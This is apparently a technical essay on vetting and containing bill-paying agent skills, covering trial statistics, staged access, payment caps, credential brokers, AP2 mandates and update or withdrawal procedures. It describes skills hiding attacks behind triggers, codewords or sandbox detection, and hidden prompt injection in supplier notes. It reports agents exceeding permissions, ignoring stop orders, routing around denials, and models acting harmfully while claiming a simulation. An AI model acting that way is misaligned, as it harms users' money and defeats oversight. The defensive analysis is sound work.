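| Chance per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
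| 1% | 1% | 5% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The last column matches the thresholds for a clean track record, but a trial reaches them much faster. A tester can run 299 imitation bills in an afternoon if several sandboxes work at once.

Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times. That would usually catch a skill that steals a password in half of its runs, but the chance of catching one that does so in 1% of runs is at most 5%. Researchers who test thousands of skills have to accept this limit, but a hub that is about to give one skill access to a bank account can run it many more times.

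### When the condition never arises

Repeating a trial can't reveal an attack if the condition that triggers it never occurs in the trial. Suppose a skill diverts half of all payments, but only when the account holds more than €10,000. If the imitation account always holds €2,000, the chance q of seeing the attack in any one run is zero, and the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs, 1 − (1 − 0)^n, is zero for every n.

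Changing the test conditions works much better. If the condition that triggers the misbehavior holds in a share c of the runs, and the skill misbehaves in a share r of those, then the chance of seeing the misbehavior in any one run is q = c × r. If the balance is above €10,000 in one run out of five, and the skill steals in half of those runs, q becomes 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and 29 runs give a 95% chance of catching the theft.

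Two reviewers examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that looked suspicious in their files but that Liu and colleagues' trial hadn't confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% of the sample, they found triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit. Many of these skills may be harmless, but the trial couldn't show what they would do once triggered. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If that share holds for all 4,130, the trial missed about 78 such attacks, about half the number of malicious skills it confirmed (157).

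An auditor can list every condition in the skill's files, such as a date, a balance, a country setting or a particular bank. The tester then creates each one and moves the machine's clock forward so that a trial covers several months of bills. The tester should also run every script in the package directly. Pandey and colleagues found a family of listings with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings. No skill file mentions the script, so an ordinary trial never runs it.

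Some triggers are harder to create. Two of the skills that Liu and colleagues examined stayed dormant until they received a specific codeword. A skill may also detect that it is in a sandbox, for example from unusual timing or files found only there, and suppress the attack. The tester can remove the obvious signs but can't be sure that no others remain.

The agent's model may also behave differently if it thinks the household is imaginary. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in simulations. Two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the model that published the malicious package. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better with a real bank account, but the older model had also said it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. A hub therefore shouldn't excuse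 an unauthorised payment because the agent seemed to know the money was fake.

A malicious publisher can also write a skill that misbehaves only after real money has moved, for example once a supplier confirms a payment sent by a real bank. A simulated bank can't trigger this behavior, so the first test for it has to use a live account with very little money at stake.

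## Limited access to live accounts

A skill can get its first live access without any power over money. The bill-paying skill can start by proposing payments that the household makes itself. It can then read accounts, pay small bills after the user approves each one, and finally pay known suppliers without approval. Each stage needs a limit that holds even if the skill turns out to be malicious.

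### Four stages

| Stage | Credential | Limit | Evidence | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose payments | None, the household uploads its bills | The skill can only write drafts | Each draft, compared with what the household pays | 60 households go a month without a draft for the wrong payee or amount |
| 2. Read accounts | Short-lived tokens for a bills-only mailbox and the bank balance, with supplier passwords kept in a broker | No sending, deleting or paying | Every address the skill contacts, any use of a decoy, any missed bill | A month without an unapproved contact, a decoy alert or a wrong draft |
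| 3. Pay after approval | A single-use credential for one payee and one amount | €50 a day per household, existing payees only | The draft before corrections, the user's decision, the supplier's next statement | Two monthly statements confirm every payment, and users catch most planted false bills |
| 4. Pay known payees alone | A signed permission for each supplier, valid for three months | €50 a day and €300 a month at first | Statements, a random sample of payments, alerts for unusual amounts | The permission expires, and the household renews it or returns to stage 3 |

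These thresholds are suggestions, and a hub could reasonably choose others.

In stage 1, the household should see each draft only after paying the bill, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a reviewer who may have stopped checking. Sixty households with ten bills each produce 600 drafts a month. If bills within a household are as correlated as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.1), these drafts provide as much information as about 316 independent ones. A month without failures would then rule out a failure rate of 1%.

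Stage 2, the first graduation, deserves more caution than "read-only" suggests, because nobody can undo a leak. The hub can plant a fake password-reset link in the mailbox that raises an alert if anyone opens it. A thief could still copy the mail without opening the link, so limiting the mailbox to bills protects the household more than a month without alerts does.

The cap in stage 3 also limits the evidence, because the skill's record will contain no large bills if the household pays its €180 heating bill by hand. The engineering blog tianpan.co suggests widening access by amount. An agent would first handle refunds under $50, then $100, then $200, and build a separate record at each step. The household could raise its cap the same way.

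Some households will never want stage 4. Mastercard reports that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. A household with ten bills a month can stay at stage 3 with little inconvenience.

### Exposure, group sizes and caps

A hub can calculate exposure before it lets anyone into stage 3:

exposure = users × daily cap × days to detection

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a malicious update takes the full cap from every user each day. It also assumes that access ends as soon as somebody detects the theft, so any delay in cutting off the skill adds days of theft.

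| Users | Daily cap | Days to detection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | 2 | €6,000 |
| 200 | €50 | 2 | €20,000 |
| 200 | €50 | 22 | €220,000 |
| 10,000 | €50 | 2 | €1 million |
| 10,000 | €2,000 | 2 | €40 million |

The hub can rearrange the formula to choose a group size. If its insurance covers €100,000, the cap is €50 and detection takes two days, it can admit 1,000 users. It can admit 250 if detection takes eight days, roughly as long as postmark-mcp stayed available, and only 90 if it takes 22 days, as with the copied Paperclip skills. Detection time is the hardest part to estimate, and a hub that has never measured it should assume weeks.

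With 10,000 users, the same insurance would allow a cap of only €5 a day each, which is too low for paying bills. To serve that many people, the hub needs more insurance, faster detection or a second limit. A monthly limit of €300 per household helps when detection is slow. With 200 users and a detection time of 22 days, it reduces exposure from €220,000 to €60,000, provided the theft falls within one month.

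A small first group can still produce enough evidence. If half of each household's bills fall under the €50 cap, 60 households make 600 payments in two months, which again count as about 316 independent payments. If all 600 are clean, they meet the earlier threshold of 299 for a €50 limit. The hub can then admit 200 households, and later 1,000.

Even if the possible loss per user is tolerable, it may be large enough to tempt a dishonest publisher. At €50 a day, the publisher could take €100 from each user in two days. Even if banks and users stopped half of it, the publisher would gain €50 per user, ten times the honest income in the earlier example. Restricting payments to existing payees deters theft better, because the thief can't receive the money without controlling one of those payees.

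The formula covers only money subject to the cap. A thief who copies the bank password can bypass the cap, so the skill shouldn't have the password.

### Tokens, brokers and cards

When a household connects software to its mailbox through OAuth, the mail provider usually issues the software two tokens. The software sends the access token with every request, and the provider checks that it is genuine, has not expired and permits the action. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one. A stolen access token that lasts ten minutes is soon useless, but a thief with the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens.

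API scopes are often broader than the task requires. Auth0's *The API Authorization Hierarchy of Needs* gives the example of a project management service that has a permission to create tickets, but not one limited to a particular project. The equivalent at a bank would be a permission to make payments that can't be restricted to paying the water company €60. The problem is real, although Auth0 sells authorisation software and so has an interest in pointing it out. If the provider offers no narrower scope, something else has to enforce the limit.

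A token should also work with only one service. MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation rules, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). Since June 2025, it has required a token request to name the server the token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another server. Older servers may not follow this rule.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a server now has to check each request separately. Some servers keep track of unfinished work with a handle, a string of text that passes through the conversation. Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who can read or insert a handle can exploit it. A supplier's server should therefore check who is making the request before it accepts a handle for a pending payment.

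When the skill needs a bill, a credential broker works like this:

1. The skill asks for this month's bill from supplier 4. The request contains no password or web address.
2. The broker checks the skill's access level and looks up the supplier's address and password in its own store.
3. The broker logs in, enters any one-time code and downloads the bill.
4. The broker returns the bill and keeps the password, the code and the session token.

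For a payment, the skill supplies only the supplier's number and the amount, and the broker adds the account number. This stops a forged invoice with a new account number from redirecting the money, though the invoice can still change the amount.

The broker is an attractive target because it holds everyone's secrets, so it needs a stricter audit than any single skill. It is still worth using because the hub can audit one broker more thoroughly than a thousand skills. But it gives no protection if the agent can also open a browser where the user is already logged in to their bank.

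Card networks offer a similar separation. A card token is a substitute card number that the network can restrict, for example to one merchant. Mastercard says its tokens for agents allow "programmable transaction-level controls". If the household's token works only at the electricity company, up to €150 a month, a thief who copies it can do little beyond paying bills at that company. Visa also has a wallet for agents, Visa CLI, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Card tokens don't help with suppliers that accept only bank transfers.

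### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a stage 4 payment could work as follows:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate. It might allow one payment a month to the electricity company for three months, between €20 and €150 each time and €300 in total.
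2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows these limits to the household and obtains its signature. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use it.
3. When a bill is due, the electricity company signs a checkout with the exact amount. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout.
4. The provider of the payment credential checks the signatures and the limits in ordinary code. It then releases a credential for this payment.
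5. The company checks that the checkout is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to it. Both return signed receipts.

In stage 3, the household would approve the closed mandate itself, with the exact payee and amount on the screen.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the agent reads), so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. This is the right starting point for an agent that reads email from strangers.

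The protocol still has gaps for household bills. Suppliers must sign checkouts, but most now send a PDF. The first version supports cards and similar methods, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. The documentation defines the range for each payment in whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. Two programs that interpret the field differently could disagree by a factor of 100.

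Budgets are harder to enforce than single payments. If two copies of the agent each see €300 left and each spend it, they exceed the budget by €300. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, but this rule relies partly on software that the protocol treats as a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping attempts, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

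*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's internet draft, argues that a signed token can't enforce a shared budget by itself. The draft proposes three steps: reserve, execute and commit. A ledger outside the agent reserves the money before a payment and records it as spent afterwards. If the bank never answers, the money can stay reserved until somebody finds out what happened, which also prevents a double payment.

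Valid signatures don't show that a mandate contains what the user wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rated eight as high in at least one way of deploying it. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. An attacker may only need to manipulate the catalogue, message or tool result that the agent uses to prepare the mandate, without forging anything.

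### What the other protocols verify

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which merchants and card issuers can check. According to the payments news site The Paypers, the record confirms the user's approval of the cart if the user is present. In more autonomous purchases, it gives merchants information to help them decide whether to ask for another confirmation. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

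Three protocols from 2025 have narrower purposes. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent check out with a restricted payment token. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants recognise approved agents. Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for a web request, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

| Protocol | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signatures, the user's limits, and that the payment matches the merchant's checkout | Whether the limits reflect the user's wishes, and how to settle a dispute |
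| Verifiable Intent | What the user authorised | Whether an autonomous purchase needs another confirmation |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token's merchant, maximum amount and expiry date | Whether the agent chose the right purchase |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That a request comes from a recognised agent | Whether the agent is doing what its user asked |
| x402 | That a signed payment has the amount and recipient the server requested | Whether the payment fits the owner's budget, and how to get a refund |

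None of these checks whether the household owes the money. A household also can't expect every supplier to use the same protocol. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. In August, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies formed a group to standardise authorisation for agents (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). EMVCo, the card networks' technical body, is working on a way to share what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, 2026, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*).

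### Limits outside the agent

An agent can ignore a sentence in SKILL.md such as "never pay more than €50", so the sentence doesn't enforce a limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

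Refusing a payment may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. If the agent can't pay through the broker, it might try the supplier's website with a saved card. The limit therefore has to cover every way the agent could pay.

The bank is the best place for the cap, since it can refuse a payment even if somebody has taken over the broker. A card network can do the same for cards. The broker is the next best place, and it can enforce rules that banks don't offer, such as a separate limit for each supplier. The switch that returns the skill to an earlier stage should also be outside the agent, because an agent that has gone wrong might fail to operate it.

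The rules should use fixed facts such as the payee, amount and date. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, so that a user could block a whole category. The model would have let through 14% of the tools in a blocked category. Comparing an account number with a list avoids such sorting errors.

Detecting violations that depend on what the agent did earlier takes a more complex monitor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks which files and messages an agent used to make each new file. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the success rate of attacks on one agent fell from 43% to 5%. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the results could be worse against an attacker who knows the monitor.

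### Approval fatigue

Stage 3 relies on people reading what they approve, and many don't. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic describes this as approval fatigue, although the figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be fine.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. It analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, an automatic setting had approved the action, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports had both problems.

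Standing rules worked less well than case-by-case decisions in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the seven, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

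The second group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. A third group, in which a model cut the requests from 18 to 10, blocked 54%. So asking less often didn't make people more careful. The study is only weak evidence about fatigue over months, because the task took about 11 minutes and nobody risked their own money. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with standing rules.

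The "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. The household should therefore use "never" for anything the skill doesn't need, such as adding a payee, and keep "ask" for payments the household might want.

The content of the request matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
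|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, and the percentages are rough because only 20 people saw each version. A payment request could show the household's rule and whether the account number matches earlier bills, as well as the payee, the amount and the original bill. The request should appear in the bank's app or on another screen the agent can't alter. At 33 seconds each, ten approvals a month would take five and a half minutes.

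Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Suppose the skill prompts each of 200 households to approve a wrong €50 payment. At the rates in the table, 110 would approve it after a short description and 48 with the summary, so the loss would fall from €5,500 to €2,400. A hub shouldn't lower its exposure figure to reflect this reduction, because all 200 households could still approve the payment.

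### Containment instead of vetting

If a broker holds the passwords and the bank enforces the cap, a hub might not need to vet the skill at all, because the skill never holds any secrets. Containment works equally well against careless publishers and patient thieves, and it doesn't depend on detectors or track records. AP2's documentation similarly argues that enforcing the user's limits bounds the loss even if the model chooses badly.

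The argument is nearly right for stage 1. If the skill can only write drafts and can't access the internet, the household risks little more than wasted time, so a basic scan and a sandbox trial should be enough.

The argument gets weaker as the skill gains permissions, because a permitted call can still be a mistake. Suppose the electricity bill is €84.50 and the mandate allows payments up to €150. If the skill misreads the bill as €148.50, the payment still goes through, because the payee is correct, the signature is valid and the amount is within the limit. The skill could also pay a bill that the household has already paid by direct debit, or renew an insurance policy it was meant to cancel. Limits on payees and amounts can't catch these mistakes without also blocking ordinary bills.

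Private data can also leave through a permitted call. In the main example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full rows into the file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, whom the user has approved. A broker that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow this.

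Containment also needs a short list of acceptable actions. A household has perhaps a dozen suppliers, so the list is easy to write. If a skill can buy gifts from any shop, there is little to restrict except the amount. Somebody still has to check the list, because a forged account number that gets onto it passes every later check.

Containment makes a skill easier to vet. With a broker, the auditor no longer has to follow each supplier password through the skill's scripts, and a €50 cap reduces the number of clean payments required. The auditor can then concentrate on what the skill does with the bills it reads, and the trial can test whether it pays each bill only once and in the right amount.

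## Updates and withdrawal of access

Before the bill-paying skill can pay known suppliers on its own, the hub audits one version of its files and tests that version with one model. The approval covers only what the hub examined, but the household may keep the skill for years, and much of what was examined can change without the household noticing.

### What changes after approval

The publisher can change the skill's files. Other people can change the packages it depends on, the web pages the agent reads and the remote servers it calls. The company behind the agent can also replace the model. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the programs connecting agents to servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) explains that if the tool keeps its name and version number, nothing prompts the user to approve it again.

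*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one. About 41% had changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same. More worrying for payments, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were surely routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

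At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. The real amount of change is probably higher, because the registry doesn't record servers' tool definitions. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Kraishan suspects that careless development explains both the silent changes and the security findings, so a hub could treat frequent silent changes as a reason to look more closely at a server.

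Approving a remote server covers very little of what it does. OpenAI keeps a copy of the approved tool descriptions, but calls still go to the publisher's live server, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The publisher could therefore change what a "fetch bill" tool does without changing its description.

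Web pages that a skill relies on can also change after review. The Hacker News reports that this happened with a demonstration skill from the security company AIR, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents by AIR's count.

Outside changes can also break a skill without anyone attacking it. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds, including new web addresses, new login methods and updated packages. If the electricity company redesigns its login page, the skill may stop working even though its files haven't changed. Publishers seem to pay little attention to new models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, found few skill revisions attributed to a change of model.

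### What signing and pinning guarantee

Signing and pinning both rely on a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint.

The publisher signs a release by combining the release's fingerprint with a private key, and the agent checks the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the publisher's key signed exactly these files, but it doesn't show what the files do. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a package inside the release contains malicious code, the signature covers that code too. For example, the publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the version that copied everyone's email.

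Pinning also protects users from unaudited changes by the publisher. The hub records the fingerprint of the version it audited, and the agent runs only that version. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment.

Pinning a version works only if the agent checks the files it received. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents could install code that differed from the version a marketplace had pinned. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw in Claude Code and Codex. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for GitHub Copilot in late September, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users instead of fixing it.

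| What changes | Does a signature check stop it? | Does a pin stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher changes the files | No | Yes |
| Somebody without the key changes the files | Yes | Yes |
| A package downloaded separately changes | No | Only if the hub also pins the package |
| A web page or remote server changes | No | No |
| The agent's model changes | No | No |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) adds two rules. First, an agent that has seen a newer release of a skill should reject an older one, even if its signature is valid, because an attacker could otherwise bring back a version with a known flaw. A publisher who wants to undo a bad update can release the old files under a new version number. Second, the signed description should state how thoroughly the skill has been verified, and the agent should reject any claim the signer is not authorized to make, so that publishers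 cannot promote their own skills to a higher level of verification.

### Which changes affect access

An ordinary update needn't interrupt access, because the agent can keep running the pinned version while the hub examines the new one. Access has to stop when the hub can no longer rely on the approved version, for example because a supplier's server has moved.

| Change | Effect on access | What has to happen next |
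|---|---|---|
| Wording | Keeps its level, on the old version | The new version passes a scan and the sandbox trial, and a person reads the changed lines |
| New destination for data, secrets or money | Suspends every call that would use it | A person confirms who controls the destination, and the household agrees |
| New permission | Keeps its level for existing permissions | The new permission goes through the whole process from the start |
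| New owner | Restarts the process at the lowest level | The hub checks the owner and audits the skill again, and the household agrees |
| New model | Suspends payments without approval | The skill passes the sandbox trial with the new model and builds a new record |

A new package or package version can follow the rule for wording changes if an auditor also examines the package. If the package contacts a new address or needs a new permission, the stricter rule applies.

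Changes to a skill's wording need proper testing because the wording controls what the agent does. Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure. When they tested added rules on requests where each rule applied, the share of answers that followed the rule rose by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 models. The effect was smaller when agents worked through a task and decided for themselves whether to read the skill. Even so, a publisher who adds the sentence "treat a final reminder as a new bill" could cause many double payments.

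The rule for a new owner also has to cover takeovers without a sale. AIR counted 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that were open to hijacking or had been hijacked through their repositories.

 

AIR describes all 925 as hijacked, and both figures are its own.

Badhe and colleagues tested a similar rule on 200 updates, half of them malicious. Their program rejects an update if the publisher has changed, the version number hasn't risen or a package isn't on an approved list. It flags new high-risk permissions and tools, and it scores how similar the new instructions are to the old ones, with 1 meaning identical. The program caught all 100 malicious updates. At its strictest setting, which flags any score below 0.80, it also stopped 37 of the 100 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.70, it stopped five.

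That difference matters to a hub with few reviewers. If it receives 1,000 harmless updates a month and each flagged update takes half an hour to review, the strict setting requires 185 hours of review a month and the looser one requires 25.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence for the similarity score, because only 20 of the malicious updates depended on it. None of those scored above 0.46, so they were easy to tell apart from the old text. An attacker who changes two digits of an account number would leave the instructions almost identical. The hub should use an exact comparison to find every changed line, and the similarity score only to decide which updates people read first.

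Each update should also be compared with the last version that people fully audited. *MCP-38* warns that a publisher can make a tool malicious through a series of changes that each look harmless. Comparing each update only with the version before it could miss this.

OpenAI already has different processes for different types of change. It scans published MCP servers daily, and eligible changes to tools go live after automated checks. New tools need approval, and if OpenAI holds a change to an existing tool, the old description stays in use. Publishers must submit a new package for review to change a skill, and contact support to change a server's address. This division is sensible, but a scan of the descriptions won't necessarily reveal a change in the server's code.

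### Fixes that can't wait

Careful reviews can delay security fixes. OpenAI previously locked a tool's name and description after publication and required a new review for any change, according to guidelines quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. In another forum thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer hesitated to make small improvements because approval might take another 90 days. One person replied that publication was getting faster.

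Suppose a fix for the bill-paying skill took three months. If 200 households kept using the flawed version, they could lose up to €180,000, even with a monthly limit of €300 each. If the hub suspended the skill instead, the households would have to pay 6,000 bills by hand. At five minutes per bill, that would take 500 hours, which is annoying but much better than leaving the accounts exposed.

Approving every urgent fix immediately would be a mistake. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills and found that only a small fraction of the changes made for security reasons reduced the risk reported by a scanner. Scanners can miss real improvements, so this doesn't prove that most fixes fail, but it is a good reason to require a test of the specific flaw before approval.

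An urgent fix could pass like this:

1. The publisher privately describes the flaw to the hub, which suspends the affected calls.
2. A program compares the fix with the approved version. The fix can't add a permission, a destination or an owner, and it can update a package only to close the flaw.
3. The publisher supplies a test that the old version fails and the new one passes. The hub checks both results and repeats the sandbox trial.
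4. One reviewer reads every changed line on the same day.
5. The hub releases the fix for 14 days, during which users approve each payment. Access ends after that unless a second reviewer has completed the normal review.

The restrictions in step 2 matter because a dishonest publisher will also describe a malicious update as urgent. A genuine fix that needs a new permission has to go through the normal process while the affected calls stay suspended.

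The hub should also limit how many households receive the fix before the second review. If the €300 limit applies to any 30-day period and the hub's insurance covers €100,000, the hub can send the fix to at most 333 households. The others can pay by hand for another two weeks.

### Withdrawing access

Removing a skill from a hub stops new installs but leaves existing copies in place, as happened with postmark-mcp. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), the malicious package from Anthropic's test stole credentials from a security company's scanner before PyPI took the package down, and those credentials gave access to further systems.

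Uninstalling the software may not be enough either. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that adds commands to Claude Code's settings so that they run whenever a session starts. Those settings are outside the malicious package, so they can remain after the user deletes it.

The hub should therefore withdraw access in this order:

1. Stop the calls. The credential broker and the bank refuse new requests from the skill and cancel payments that haven't gone out.
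2. Revoke the tokens. This includes refresh tokens and any sessions that are still open at suppliers' sites.
3. Replace exposed secrets. The mailbox password comes first, because a thief with access to the mailbox can reset the others.
4. Remove installed copies, along with any settings, scheduled jobs and other files they added.
5. Tell users which versions were affected, what may have leaked and what they still have to do.
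6. Reverse payments where possible, through the bank, the card company or the recipient.

Withdrawal should start at the broker, which can refuse a skill's calls from all households at once, rather than on each household's computer. If each agent checks only once a day whether the hub has withdrawn a skill, 200 households, each with a €50 daily cap, could lose another €10,000 before the last agent stops.

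Stopping the calls also protects the new secrets, which the broker might otherwise use on behalf of the same malicious skill. If the skill ran malware on the household's computer, the user should change passwords from another device, because the malware may record what they type. Passwords that never left the broker can usually stay the same, unless the skill could reach the broker's store.

To remove the copies, the hub or the user's employer has to know where they are. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* recommends its own product for this, but the idea of recording which machine downloaded which version is sound. The agent's maker can also block the fingerprints of withdrawn versions, so that a forgotten copy won't load. Before deleting anything, somebody should save the logs and one isolated copy of the skill, since the bank or the police may need them.

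The hub can't wait until step 5 to contact users, because they have to change some passwords themselves. It should send a short warning as soon as the calls stop, then a full notice once it's clear what happened. If passwords may have leaked, it should tell users to assume they did.

Users should likewise report suspicious payments to their bank on the first day, even though recovering the money may take much longer.
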